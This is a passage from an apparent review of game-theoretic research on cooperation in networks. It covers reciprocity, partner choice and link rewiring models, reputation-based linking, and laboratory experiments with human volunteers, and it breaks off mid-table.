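Among tit-for-tat players, a defector does worse than the others if (b − c)/(1 − δ) is greater than b, which simplifies to

δ > c/b.

With b = 2 and c = 1, the chance of another round must exceed one half. At δ = 0.8, two tit-for-tat players earn 5 each over an average of five rounds, while a defector earns 2 against a tit-for-tat player.

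This is again a coordination game, and tit for tat earns more than defection once over 25% of the population plays it. Under weak selection in a large population of size N, a strategy with a threshold below one third has a better than 1/N chance of taking over from a single newcomer. Tit for tat meets this condition here, unlike the cooperators in the main example of active linking, whose threshold was about 37%.

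Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The repeated prisoner's dilemma also has equilibria in which everyone defects, and others in which players alternate between cooperating and defecting (*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, 2026).

### How long links last

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct Reciprocity on Graphs*, studied reciprocity on fixed networks. Reciprocators could spread there even when rare, but the network helped most when players had few partners. Pacheco, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Repeated games and direct reciprocity under active linking*, let links form and break. Two players play until their link breaks, so its lifetime determines the number of rounds.

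The population consists of defectors and reciprocators. A reciprocator begins every new link by cooperating, but if its partner defects, the reciprocator defects until the link breaks. In the model, links last for many rounds and change much faster than strategies.

Suppose that a link between two reciprocators lasts K rounds on average, a link between a reciprocator and a defector lasts J rounds on average, and two unlinked players wait g rounds on average before they link. Over time, two reciprocators cooperate in an average of K out of every g + K rounds, and a defector exploits a reciprocator an average of once every g + J rounds. The average payoffs per round are as follows.

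| | Partner reciprocates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocate | (b − c)K/(g + K) | −c/(g + J) |
| Always defect | b/(g + J) | 0 |

Dividing every entry by 1/(g + J) gives the payoffs of an ordinary repeated game in which two reciprocators cooperate for

s = K(g + J)/(g + K)

rounds. Reciprocators can resist defectors if b/c > s/(s − 1). This is the condition δ > c/b with 1 − 1/s in place of δ.

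For example, let b = 2, c = 1, K = 50, J = 5 and g = 5. Two reciprocators are linked 91% of the time, and each earns 0.91 per round. A defector exploits each reciprocator once every ten rounds, so it gains 0.2 per round and the reciprocator loses 0.1. The effective number of rounds s is about 9.1, and any b/c above 1.12 is enough. Reciprocators earn more than defectors once they make up about 12% of the population.

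The result in this example depends on memory. If cooperators had the same links but cooperated in every round, a defector would earn 1 per round from each of them, more than the 0.91 that cooperators earn from each other, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

Memory also reverses the effect of staying linked to a defector. If mixed links last 20 rounds instead of five, a defector's income from each reciprocator falls from 0.2 to 0.08, because it exploits the reciprocator only once in 25 rounds. Its income from an unconditional cooperator would rise from 1 to 1.6. A reciprocator remembers a partner only until their link ends. Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of long mixed links seems counterintuitive, but explain that a reciprocator has nothing more to lose after the first round, whereas breaking the link lets the defector return and exploit it again.

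For the same reason, forming links too eagerly harms reciprocators. The value of s is close to K, the number of rounds between two reciprocators, when g is large, and close to J when g is small, because defectors then quickly replace the links they lose. If a mixed link lasts only one round and the players link again at once, s equals 1 and no benefit is large enough. The model excludes this case by assuming that links are long, but a defector that could choose when to leave would want it.

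### When leaving is a choice

In *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025), each player has one partner at a time. After every round, a pair breaks up by chance with probability 1 − δ, and either player may also choose to leave. Players without a partner enter a pool and get a new partner at random before the next round. They know nothing about the new partner's past, and there is no penalty for changing partners.

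Under these rules, a population in which everyone cooperates from the first round cannot be stable. A newcomer could defect, leave and do the same to the next partner, earning b in every round while the others earn b − c, so tit for tat is no longer an equilibrium. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara had shown in 2009 that players can protect themselves by starting each partnership with some rounds of mutual defection. Researchers call this a trust-building phase, though the trust comes from staying rather than from defecting.

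Graser and colleagues give a formula for its length in a 2024 working-paper version. If players defect for the first T rounds, then cooperate, and leave any partner who departs from this pattern, their strategy is an equilibrium when

b/c ≥ (1 − δ^(T+1))/(δ − δ^(T+1)).

The table applies the formula at δ = 0.8.

| Initial rounds of defection | Smallest b/c required | Share of rounds with cooperation |
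|---|---|---|
| 0 | none is enough | – |
| 1 | 2.25 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 64% |
| 3 | 1.51 | 51% |

With b = 2 and c = 1, one round of waiting is too short to deter defection. A player who waits one round, defects in round 2 and then leaves earns an average of 0.89 per round, compared with 0.8 for the others. If the wait is two rounds, a player who defects right after it and leaves earns 0.52, compared with 0.64 for the others. Tit for tat could sustain cooperation in every round at this b/c if players couldn't leave, so the option to leave seems likely to reduce cooperation.

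The simulations had the opposite result. They used 100 players, whose strategies evolved through selection and random mutation. Each strategy was a small machine whose current state determined whether the player cooperated, defected or left, and the partner's move determined the next state. In the comparison runs, players could not leave. Graser and colleagues varied b/c from 1 to 6 and δ from 0.01 to 0.95. For every combination, cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave as without it, and averaged over all combinations it was 42% higher. They warn that this percentage depends on the range of b/c.

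### Getting out of universal defection

One reason for the increase is that universal defection ends sooner. In these simulations no strategy lasts forever, because mutants that do equally well can replace it by chance, and other strategies can then invade. Without the option to leave, defectors may be replaced by players who also defect at first but would cooperate in response to cooperation. A mutant that cooperates first can then spread, provided δ is high enough.

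The option to leave adds a route out of universal defection that works at any δ. In a population of defectors, a player who defects once and leaves earns the same as everyone else, so this behaviour can spread by chance. Once everyone leaves after one round, staying is unusual and can serve as a signal. A mutant can defect in the first round, stay, and cooperate if its partner has stayed too. It earns nothing against the old type, but neither does the old type against itself. Two such mutants recognise each other by staying and then cooperate. The option to leave therefore makes universal defection less stable at low δ, where the route through returned cooperation doesn't work.

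### Why lasting partners are alike

The other reason concerns who stays with whom. Graser and colleagues compare two strategies, the leaver and the retaliator, which both defect in the first round and cooperate from the second. If the partner defects after the first round, the leaver ends the partnership, while the retaliator stays and defects for the rest of it.

Suppose that half the population are leavers and half always defect, with δ = 0.8. Pairs of the same type last five rounds on average, but mixed pairs last only 1.8 because the leaver ends them after round 2. At any time, about 74% of each type therefore have a partner of their own type. This similarity comes entirely from mixed pairs separating sooner, since the pool matches players at random and nobody copies a partner. If retaliators replace the leavers, mixed pairs last as long as any others, and that share falls to half.

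This resemblance between partners requires only that players experience how a partner behaves. It does not require inheritance or copying, unlike the resemblance between relatives or between neighbours on a fixed network. Graser and colleagues argue that it is a better match for lasting cooperation among unrelated people.

### Leaving against retaliating

A lone defector does better among leavers than among retaliators. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, it earns 1.33 per round among leavers, because each partner it exploits leaves, freeing it to exploit another. Among retaliators it earns only 0.48, because it exploits each partner once and then gets nothing until chance ends the partnership. The others earn 1.6 in both populations. Retaliation loses its advantage if the defector leaves each partner after round 2, because the defector then earns 1.33 among retaliators too.

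When defectors are more common, leaving is better for the cooperators. The payoff formulas give the following results for the same b, c and δ.

| | Leavers and defectors | Retaliators and defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators' payoff per round, equal numbers | 1.06 | 0.72 |
| Defectors' payoff per round, equal numbers | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Starting share cooperators need to win | 5% | 12.5% |

Defectors also earn more in a population of leavers because they find new partners to exploit. But the leavers gain more, since they spend less time in useless partnerships and more with each other.

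A player who stays with a defector earns 0 until the pair breaks up, so leaving is worthwhile if the expected payoff from the next partner is positive. This holds as long as defectors make up less than (b − c)/(b − cδ) of the pool, or 91% in this example. Graser and colleagues prove that in a mixture of retaliators, leavers and defectors, defectors do best whenever retaliators do better than leavers.

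Leavers protect an established cooperative population better than retaliators only if a defector appears early enough. When everyone cooperates after the first round, nobody has to punish anyone, so players who have lost the ability to punish can spread by chance. If they take over completely before a defector appears, it makes no difference whether the original players would have left or retaliated. If the defector appears earlier, leavers separate from it and recover more easily than retaliators. In a calculation with 40 players, raising the mutation rate therefore favoured leavers, until mutations became so frequent that selection hardly mattered.

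Graser and colleagues conclude that partner choice seems at least as powerful as reciprocity for the evolution of cooperation. Their main comparison supports a narrower claim, because players who could leave could also retaliate. The 42% therefore measures what leaving adds to reciprocity, not how leaving alone compares with reciprocity alone. Players who leave also get a new partner at once, which favours leaving, although it also helps defectors who run away.

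Hruschka and Henrich (2006) had also found that players who choose their partners can benefit from being wary of newcomers. In their model, players with successful strategies kept track of partners over a medium term, forgave some defections, and tended to defect against strangers once they had enough partners. In both models, lasting relationships depend on treating new partners worse than established ones.

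### Cooperating first, then responding to history

In *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (Abián, Bernad and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, players do best when they are generous to strangers. The model has 30, 100 or 200 simulated players, who form and cut links over 300 turns. Each remembers how every partner has treated it, but there is no gossip or public reputation. The payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, minus 2 per turn for the upkeep of each link. Two cooperators therefore gain 1 each and two defectors lose 1 each, while an exploited cooperator loses 2 and the defector gains 3. Retaliating against a defector reduces a player's loss from 2 to 1 per turn, but the player must end the link to stop losing.

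Three personality traits differ between players. Extraversion sets the number of partners a player wants, from 1 to 10. Openness determines how often it looks for partners beyond the partners of its partners. Agreeableness, a number between 0 and 1, is its probability of cooperating with someone new. After the first meeting, the probability of cooperating is a weighted average of agreeableness and the partner's record:

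(weight on disposition) × agreeableness + (weight on history) × (past cooperations + agreeableness/2)/(past rounds + 1/2).

The weights add up to 1. If a player has agreeableness 0.5 and its partner defected in both of their rounds, the player cooperates with probability 0.18 when history has a weight of 0.8, and 0.42 when the weight is 0.2. If the partner cooperated both times, the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.58.

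A player starts cutting links when it has more than 80% of the partners it wants. It gives each partner a risk score of 2D/(2D + C + 1), where D and C are the numbers of times that partner defected and cooperated, and its chance of cutting a partner is proportional to that partner's score. One defection counts about as much as two cooperations because a player loses twice as much when exploited as it gains from mutual cooperation. A player that wants five partners and has six will cut one per turn on average, most likely the one with the highest score, unless none of them has ever defected, in which case it cuts none.

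The table gives the average total payoff per player after 300 turns, over 20 runs for each population size. Abián and colleagues drew the players' agreeableness from distributions with means of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

| Mean agreeableness | History 80% | History 50% | History 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1,008 | 904 | 876 |
| 0.5 | 415 | 338 | 319 |
| 0.25 | −342 | −381 | −388 |

Populations did best when players were likely to cooperate at first and then gave heavy weight to history, though initial cooperation mattered much more. By a rough calculation, players who ignored history and cooperated with probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 would earn 0.69, 0.25 and −0.31 per link per turn. With 4.5 partners each, that comes to about 930, 340 and −420 over 300 turns, not far from the simulated results. The estimate depends on the assumed number of partners, but it suggests that memory and partner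 choice improved the outcome only moderately. In the populations least likely to cooperate at first, nearly everyone would have been better off with no partners. Reciprocity did not prevent this, probably because players who usually begin by defecting give each other little cooperation to return.

Abián and colleagues also report that relying on history reduces inequality and the share of players who end with a loss. This holds for players who use only history compared with those who use only disposition, but among the three mixtures in the table, the even one usually did best on both measures. At mean agreeableness 0.5, the Gini coefficient (0 means perfect equality) was 0.19 for the even mixture, 0.28 when history had more weight and 0.30 when disposition did.

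Whether agreeableness benefits a player depends on whether others respond to it. With 100 players and mean agreeableness 0.5, the rank correlation between agreeableness and payoff was 0.72 when history had a weight of 80%, 0.24 when the weights were equal, and −0.75 when history had a weight of 20%. Averaged over population sizes, the correlation became positive after about four turns with the 80% weight and 66 with equal weights. Agreeable players lose at first to partners who exploit them and recover as others return their cooperation.

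Players in this model never copy strategies or die, so the results show which dispositions earn higher payoffs but not whether they would spread. The researchers ran no comparison with fixed links, so the separate effect of cutting links is unknown. They studied only one set of payoffs and assumed that players observe every move correctly and never forget.

### What happens to memory when a link ends

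In the 2008 model, the reciprocator forgets a defector when their link breaks, so breaking the link gives the defector another chance to exploit it. In the model of Graser and colleagues, players also start afresh with each partner, but they can evolve to protect themselves by defecting at the start of every partnership. In the model of Abián and colleagues, players remember former partners, so a returning defector meets a player who already distrusts it. Long links with defectors should then lose the advantage they had in the 2008 model, because the reciprocator no longer needs to keep the link to avoid being exploited again. The defector can still exploit strangers, because nobody warns them.

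The effect of memory on who stays together also differs between models. In the 2025 model, leavers quit a partner after a single defection, which sorts the population strongly. Players in the model by Abián and colleagues tolerate defectors until they have nearly as many partners as they want, and then cut links by chance. The correlation between partners' agreeableness in their model was at most 0.17, reached only in highly agreeable populations. Remembering more about a partner therefore doesn't necessarily produce more similar partners if players are slow to act on what they remember.

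In both network models, a bad experience with one partner doesn't affect how a player treats another. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* finds that when experiences do spill over between partners, cooperation is harder to maintain and players need to be more forgiving than tit for tat. The harm is greater in densely connected groups. In the learning simulations in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, cooperation also stayed low when players linked their decisions in two games with different partners. Having many partners could therefore weaken reciprocity even if players can leave, since a defector may already have changed how its victim treats everyone else.

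## Rewiring rules that evolve, or that use reputation and distance (2007–2016)

In most of the models so far, every player follows the same rule for changing partners, but some people leave a bad partner at once while others stay for years. Several research groups therefore let the rule evolve, so that players copy each other's way of handling partners as well as their behaviour in the game. Other groups let players choose new partners by reputation, or made distant partners harder to reach.

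### How quickly to leave a defector

Van Segbroeck and colleagues (2008) gave each player in the 2006 model a willingness to act, η, between 0 and 1. A player who copies a partner's strategy also copies the partner's η.

When the simulation picks a link between a cooperator and a defector, each of them joins the contest over the link with a probability equal to its own η. If both join, their payoffs decide the winner as before. If only one joins, it gets its way, and if neither does, the link stays. A cooperator with willingness η_C therefore leaves a defector with willingness η_D with probability

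η_C(1 − η_D) + η_C η_D × (the cooperator's chance of winning a contest).

The cooperator in the earlier example, who earns 30 points less than the defector, wins a contest with probability 0.46 at β = 0.005. Its chance of leaving depends strongly on both players' willingness:

| Cooperator's η | Defector's η | Chance that the cooperator leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.23 |
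| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |

The runs started with 1,000 players, who had 30 partners each and values of η spread evenly between 0 and 1. The game was the donation game with b = T and c = T − 1, and the highest possible W was 5. For each temptation, the researchers examined η in 1,000 runs that ended in full cooperation and 1,000 that ended in full defection.

Selection strongly favoured quick reactions among cooperators only when T was between 1.8 and 2.1, the range in which the usual winner changes from cooperators to defectors. At lower temptations, cooperators won easily and soon had no defectors to cut ties with, so the final mix of η looked much like the starting mix. Van Segbroeck and colleagues describe the competition in the 1.8 to 2.1 range as an arms race, because quick defectors also did better than slow ones.

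Winning defectors were quicker than average at every level of temptation, most clearly at low levels. This may be partly because the η figures for defectors come only from runs that defectors won, and at low temptation they probably had to be unusually quick to win.

The researchers conclude that loyalty is a disadvantage for both the individual and the group. But loyalty in this model only means staying with a defector, because two cooperators never part, whatever their η. Changing partners carries no penalty, and a player cannot improve a partner's behaviour by staying. In the 2008 model of direct reciprocity, where players could defect in return, long-lasting links with defectors were an advantage.

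Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues studied the same question with active linking in *Coevolution of Cooperation, Response to Adverse Social Ties and Network Structure* (2010). They found that cooperation increases with the number of different ways players can respond to bad partners, and extended this result from the prisoner's dilemma to the other two-player social dilemmas.

The formulas for active linking suggest one reason. In the earlier example with b = 1 and c = 0.5, cooperators break links with defectors at a rate of 0.8, and a lone defector earns less than the cooperators around it. If every cooperator broke these links at a rate of only 0.32, a lone defector would earn more than the cooperators and could spread. But if more than about 15% of cooperators break links at the faster rate, the defector still earns less, so a minority of quick cooperators can protect the slow ones.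 The slow ones lose nothing by being slow while there are no defectors, so the quick minority may shrink by chance until a defector can invade.

*Different Reactions to Adverse Neighborhoods in Games of Cooperation* (2012) compared players who rewire some of their links with players who move away and form a new neighbourhood. Rewiring generally helped cooperation more than moving, but a mixture of the two could help even more.

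### Cooperators who never drop anyone

In *Cyclic coevolution of cooperative behaviors and network structures*, Suzuki, Kato and Arita (2008) let players inherit their rules for dropping partners. Each player has four genes, each with two settings. The genes determine whether the player cooperates or defects, whether it adds a link to a random player in every step, whether it drops all partners who acted as it did, and whether it drops all who acted differently.

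In each step, every player first plays all its partners. It then copies all four genes of its highest-earning partner if that partner earned more than it did, with a small chance of mutation in each gene. Finally, it drops and adds links. The game is the weak prisoner's dilemma, but each round has a fixed cost for both players. With T = 1.2 and a cost of 0.5, two cooperators earn 0.5 each, and a defector earns 0.7 from a cooperator. Two defectors lose 0.5 each, as does a cooperator who meets a defector.

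At these settings, the 1,000 players often went through repeated cycles of cooperation and collapse. Three types, all of which added a link in every step, took turns dominating the population. The table shows one cycle.

| Step | Most common type | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 389 | defectors who drop other defectors | sparse, with about three links per defector |
| 415 | cooperators who drop nobody | becoming denser |
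| 462 | cooperators who drop nobody | dense |
| 471 | defectors who drop nobody | dense |
| about 480 | defectors who drop other defectors | sparse again |

At the start of the cycle, most defectors are linked to other defectors and have negative payoffs. A few small clusters of cooperators survive around players with many cooperating partners, whose payoffs are about 2. When a defector links to one of these clusters by chance, it tends to find a partner with a higher payoff and become a cooperator. The clusters grow until cooperators fill the population.

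The cooperators then keep adding links at random. With k cooperating partners, a defector earns 0.7k and a cooperator earns 0.5k, so a cooperator stays ahead only if it has at least 1.4 times as many cooperating partners as the defector. This is common while a few cooperators have far more links than anyone else. Once the network is dense, a new defector starts with plenty of partners, and defection spreads within about nine steps. Everyone then loses payoff on many worthless links. Mutants who drop their links to other defectors escape these losses and spread just as quickly, which returns the network to its sparse state.

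Cooperators who dropped defectors never became common, although leaving defectors protects cooperators in most other models. Suzuki and colleagues attribute this to the order of events. Players copy strategies first, then choose whom to drop based on what their partners did before the copying. A cooperator who drops all defectors therefore also drops those who have just copied it and become cooperators, so it cannot build a cluster. Cooperators who drop other cooperators fail because they cut their best links.

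This differs from the 2008 model of Van Segbroeck and colleagues, where cooperators that leave defectors quickly have an advantage, because copying works differently in the two models. In the 2008 model, payoffs barely affect copying at β = 0.005, so a cooperator gains little by waiting for a defector to copy it and does better to leave. In the model of Suzuki and colleagues, a defector copies a cooperator with a higher payoff in the next step unless another partner earns even more, so the cooperator can benefit from keeping the defector as a partner.

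The cycles occurred when temptation and the cost of playing were both moderate. They were most frequent at T = 1.2 and a cost of 0.5, averaging 4.9 in 500 steps. Cooperation was highest at T = 1.05 and a cost of 0.3, averaging 83%. When both values were high, the population settled permanently into a state where almost everyone defected and had few links. A tenfold increase in mutation had the same effect in more than half the runs, because new defectors kept breaking up the clusters. Doubling the population made little difference.

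When players could drop at most ten partners of each kind per step, the cycles slowed down and the network became denser with each cycle. Cooperation still collapsed, but the network did not become sparse again, because that depended on players being able to drop all their partners at once.

### Choosing partners by reputation

In the models of Santos and colleagues and of Suzuki and colleagues, a player chooses a new partner without knowing how that partner behaves. Fu, Hauert and colleagues (2008), in *Reputation-Based Partner Choice Promotes Cooperation in Social Networks*, gave players this information. A player either copies a partner's strategy or drops the partner with the lowest reputation. After dropping a partner, the player links either to the partner of a partner with the highest reputation or to a random member of the population.

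Cooperation could prevail under this rule, but players had to change partners more often when temptation was higher or the network was denser. Santos and colleagues had found the same two effects without reputation. When Fu and colleagues removed reputation from partner switching, cooperation did much worse.

Cooperation also increased with the tendency to choose partners' partners over random players. This appears to contradict Hanaki and colleagues, who found that meeting partners through friends harmed cooperation. In the reputation model, however, a player choosing among its partners' partners takes the one with the best reputation, whereas a player looking elsewhere chooses at random. The advantage of choosing partners' partners may therefore come entirely from the better information.

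Several later models measure reputation by the number of times a player has cooperated, but this count is slow to reflect changes in behaviour. A player who cooperates for 100 rounds and then starts to defect keeps a score of 100, and someone who starts to cooperate at that moment needs 100 rounds to catch up. In the meantime, anyone choosing by reputation prefers the defector. Fu and colleagues also studied a discounted reputation, in which older behaviour counts for less. If every past action loses 10% of its weight per round, the new cooperator overtakes the new defector after seven rounds. Discounting also makes a long record of cooperation count for less.

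*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a 2021 review, says this kind of partner choice leads to stable cooperation in a highly cohesive network, with free-riders abandoned by their partners. *Reputation-Based Conditional Interaction Supports Cooperation in Well-Mixed Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Chen, Schick and colleagues, 2012) models a population with no lasting network. Players meet a sample of the population and interact only with those whose reputation falls within their tolerance range. A player's reputation reflects how many partners they have just cooperated with. Cooperation did best at a moderate tolerance, so players need not be as selective as possible. *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations* (Kun, Boza and Scheuring, 2010) likewise found that rules for rejecting unwanted partners and seeking better ones helped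 most in groups of intermediate size.

### Near and distant partners

The models described so far measure distance by the number of links between two players, if they measure it at all. *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks* (Khoo, Fu and Pauls, 2016) adds geography. Players occupy a square lattice whose opposite edges join, and each starts with 12 partners. Links to the four nearest players are permanent, like ties to close family or immediate neighbours, while links to the eight players two steps away can be rewired. The average number of partners stays at 12.

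Each player has a local or a global range, which others copy along with its strategy. A local player can link to anyone up to three steps away at no cost. A global player can link to anyone on the lattice but pays a search cost, usually 0.2, each time it changes a partner.

In each step, one random player either changes a partner or compares payoffs with a partner under the Fermi rule. To change a partner, the player drops the one with the lowest reputation among those it can drop, where reputation measures how often a player has cooperated. With a certain probability, it then links to the player with the highest reputation within its range, and otherwise it links to a random player within that range. The payoffs are those of Wu and colleagues, in which a larger u makes defection more profitable.

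Khoo and colleagues first compared single runs with 400 players, u = 0.1, and partner changes as frequent as payoff comparisons. When everyone had a global range, cooperators gained partners from across the lattice, became hubs and won. When everyone had a local range, cooperators did well for a while but eventually lost. Local links reach only the 24 players within three steps, so nobody could have more than 24 partners and large hubs could not form. When range could evolve, cooperators won again, and many of them had a global range.

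In larger simulations, the outcome depended on how quickly partners changed and how much defectors gained:

| Conditions | Most common type |
|---|---|
| fast partner changes, low u | global cooperators |
| between the two extremes | often local cooperators |
| slow partner changes, high u | global defectors |

Global search helps defectors as well as cooperators. A defector surrounded by other defectors benefits from finding cooperators elsewhere, and even where cooperation prevailed, more of the remaining defectors searched globally than locally.

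Local search alone could not sustain cooperation, but local cooperators can succeed once global cooperators have reduced defection. In one set of runs, global cooperators drove out the defectors, and local cooperators then replaced the global ones. Once everyone cooperates, a distant partner is no better than a near one, but searching globally still reduces a player's payoff.

The loss of payoff that decides this is very small. When one event in five is a partner change, a global player has lost on average only about 0.025 since its last payoff comparison, while a cooperator with 12 cooperating partners earns 12. This loss hardly affects any one comparison, but after the defectors have gone, little else distinguishes the two types.

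Better information about reputation always increased cooperation, but it did not always increase the share of global cooperators. With u = 0.2 and one partner change for every four comparisons, global cooperators were most common when players had a 15% chance of finding the best-reputed player. Defectors did better when there was less information, while more information let local cooperators find each other without losing payoff to a wider search. Khoo and colleagues conclude that long-distance cooperation needs an intermediate amount of information, but in their supplementary results the share of global cooperators rose steadily again above a 50% chance.

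The success of local cooperators also depends on who must agree to a link. In the main model, only the player who searches pays for a distant link, so a local player can receive one for free. In another version, the recipient accepts only partners within its own range, and both players pay for a distant link. Local players then cannot link to distant partners, and a local range never became the most common.

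When cooperators with a global range did well, the network developed the small-world pattern seen in real social networks. A few links connected almost any two players, as in a random network, but a player's partners were roughly ten times as likely to be linked to each other. Evolving range preferences can therefore produce this pattern without design. Intermediate ranges seem to give a weaker effect. When preferences could take any value from 3 to 30 steps, starting from an average of about 16, the median in the final populations was 18 or 19.

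### How much depends on hubs

Most of these models add up a player's payoffs, which rewards cooperators for having many partners. On fixed networks, dividing payoffs by the number of partners removes the benefit of hubs, but cooperation survived this change in Yoshino and Masuda's simulations of active linking.

Their settings help explain why. They kept the payoffs and breaking rates of the earlier active linking example but lowered both types' propensity to form links from 0.4 to 0.15, so cooperators spend less time linked to defectors. When half the population cooperates, the formulas give cooperators an average payoff of about 0.37 per link and defectors 0.29. At a propensity of 0.4, defectors had the slightly higher average.

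Full cooperation is still not stable with averaged payoffs, at least if everyone has average surroundings. By the same calculation, defectors earn more per link once cooperators exceed about 64% of the population, so the formulas point to a mixture of the two types.

Yoshino and Masuda also tested whether hubs affected cooperation in some other way. In their first simulations, the number of partners per player varied only about as much as in a random network. They then made some players much more likely than others to receive links, which made the number of partners far more unequal. The level of cooperation hardly changed, whether payoffs were summed or averaged. It also changed little when the simulations started from a sparse network instead of one in which everyone was linked. Cooperation in active linking therefore depends mainly on who is linked to whom, not on a few players having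 most of the links.

Szolnoki and Perc reached a similar conclusion in 2009 with a model in which players do not choose partners. A player loses links when it adopts a new strategy or when its number of partners passes a limit, and new links appear at random at regular intervals. Losses and gains balance, so the number of partners varies between players about as much as it did at the start. Cooperation still survived over the whole range of temptation they studied. They attribute this to competition between groups of players that form as links disappear. Hubs are therefore only one way for a changing network to support cooperation.

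### Games in which cooperation is not the best outcome

*Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society* found that players who could dismiss partners and form new links cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and also coordinated in the stag hunt. A rule inspired by the model of Zimmermann and colleagues also worked in both games by producing cooperative hubs.

The same rule seems to do harm in two games, leader and hero, where a pair earns the most in total when one player cooperates and the other defects. In a leader game with T = 3, S = 2, R = 1 and P = 0, for example, such a pair earns 5, while two cooperators earn only 2. Players who meet repeatedly could take turns receiving the larger payoff.

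A cooperative hub makes this difficult because its partners tend to copy its choice. If everyone cooperates, each player earns 1 per link, less than half the average of 2.5 in a pair who choose differently.

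## Experiments with people (2011–2026)

In most of the models described so far, players copy partners who earn more and leave partners who defect, but real people might do neither. Since about 2011, researchers have paid volunteers to play the prisoner's dilemma on networks, with and without the option of changing partners. Cooperation usually lasts longer when people can choose their partners, but researchers disagree about how often they need to choose and why choosing helps.

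Experiments on fixed networks had found that network structure did little to help cooperation. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) placed groups of 24 people on five fixed networks, ranging from separate cliques to a random network. They played a public goods game, a relative of the prisoner's dilemma in which each person decides how much to contribute to a project that benefits the people around them. The shape of the network had no significant effect on contributions.

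### Letting people leave

In *Co-evolution of behavior and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011) tested 200 students at the University of Göttingen in groups of ten. Each student played 30 rounds with three partners, without knowing the number of rounds in advance, and could cooperate with one partner while defecting against another. Two cooperators earned €0.25 each and two defectors earned nothing. When only one player defected, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator lost €0.10. Half the groups kept the same partners throughout. In the other half, either partner could end a partnership after any round, and the computer then paired both with other people who needed a partner.

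Cooperation averaged 48% when people had fixed partners and about 72% when they could leave them. Half of all links ended after the first round, but only 11% after the last. People mostly left defectors, and partnerships that began with mutual cooperation lasted longer. The more cooperative students tended to end up in triangles of mutual partners, although nobody could see any links but their own.

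These students could also retaliate, as in the 2008 model of direct reciprocity, but they left defectors even though reciprocators in that model benefit from staying. Unlike the model's players, the students could recognise former partners by their aliases, and about 90% could later identify everyone they had played with. They would therefore remember a defector who returned. Staying with a defector also earned nothing, so they risked little by trying someone else.

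*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) tested whether the speed of network change affects cooperation. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) reanalyzes the same data and describes the design. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and played in groups of about 20. Each player had to choose the same action toward all partners. Cooperating cost 50 points per partner and gave each partner 100. This is the donation game with b/c = 2, the hardest prisoner's dilemma in the 2006 simulations.

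After each round, the computer randomly selected 10% of all pairs of players in the slow condition and 30% in the fast one. One player in each selected pair, chosen at random, learned what the other had just done. That player could then cut the link between them, or make one if there was none, without the other player's consent.

Cooperation remained high in the fast condition but declined in the slow condition, as it did when the network stayed fixed and when the computer reshuffled it at random every round. Reshuffling gave people many new partners, so new partners alone were not enough to sustain cooperation. The difference between 10% and 30% was consistent with the threshold speed that the models predict, but two speeds can't distinguish a threshold from a gradual improvement.

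### Choosing anyone in the group

*Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012) tested a much wider range of speeds and let people decide whom to approach. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds. Each person started with five partners, either in one of four separate cliques or in a random network. The starting network made little difference.

After every one, three or six rounds, depending on the condition, each person could make up to one, three or five changes to their links. They could cut a link without anyone's consent or propose a new one, which the other person had to accept. A rejected proposal still counted as a change. Everyone could see what all the other players had done in up to five previous rounds.

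On fixed networks, cooperation declined as the game went on. When people could change partners after every round or every third round, cooperation started higher and stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game. It then collapsed in the last few rounds and ended as low as on fixed networks.

Wang and colleagues found that one partner change every three rounds, or three per person over the whole game, was enough to increase cooperation significantly. The effect was small when people had only one opportunity to change partners, halfway through the game. More frequent changes increased cooperation further, but each increase in frequency added less than the one before, and there was no threshold frequency.

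Three changes in 12 rounds is a far slower rate than the critical W of about 4 in the 2006 simulations. But the two rates are hard to compare, because a person in the experiment could look over the whole group and make each change where it helped most.

The collapse at the end is easier to explain. Every game lasted 12 rounds, so losing partners near the end did a defector little harm. The participants also had plenty of practice. Wang and colleagues ran 94 games with only 108 people, so the average participant played about 21 times.

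### Why cooperators kept defectors as partners

In the first 82 games, link cuts made up only 10% of all changes, whereas in most of the models, cooperators leave defectors when they can. Cooperators accepted about 40% of the links that defectors proposed to them and rarely cut these links later. They still had more links with each other than chance would produce, mainly because they avoided proposing links to defectors. Defectors proposed links to other defectors more than twice as often as to cooperators.

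The payoffs explain why cutting was rare.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | −1 |
| Defect | 7 | 1 |

A cooperator who cuts a link to a defector saves 1 point per round, and a new link to a cooperator earns 4. A player with a limited number of changes therefore gains more by adding links to cooperators than by cutting links to defectors.

When people could make three or five changes to their links after every round, almost everyone was linked to everyone else by round 4, so there was almost nobody left to add. Cutting a link to a defector no longer meant giving up a new partner, yet cooperators who met a few defectors in later rounds started to defect instead of cutting the links.

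The payoffs also favour defecting against a defector over cutting the link. Cooperating with a defector loses 1 point, cutting the link gives 0 and defecting gains 1. But people chose one action for all their partners, so anyone who retaliated against a defector also defected against cooperators. Those cooperators then had a reason to defect as well, and defection spread through a network in which nearly everyone was connected.

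Wang and colleagues tested this explanation in 12 more games with two changed payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | −5 |
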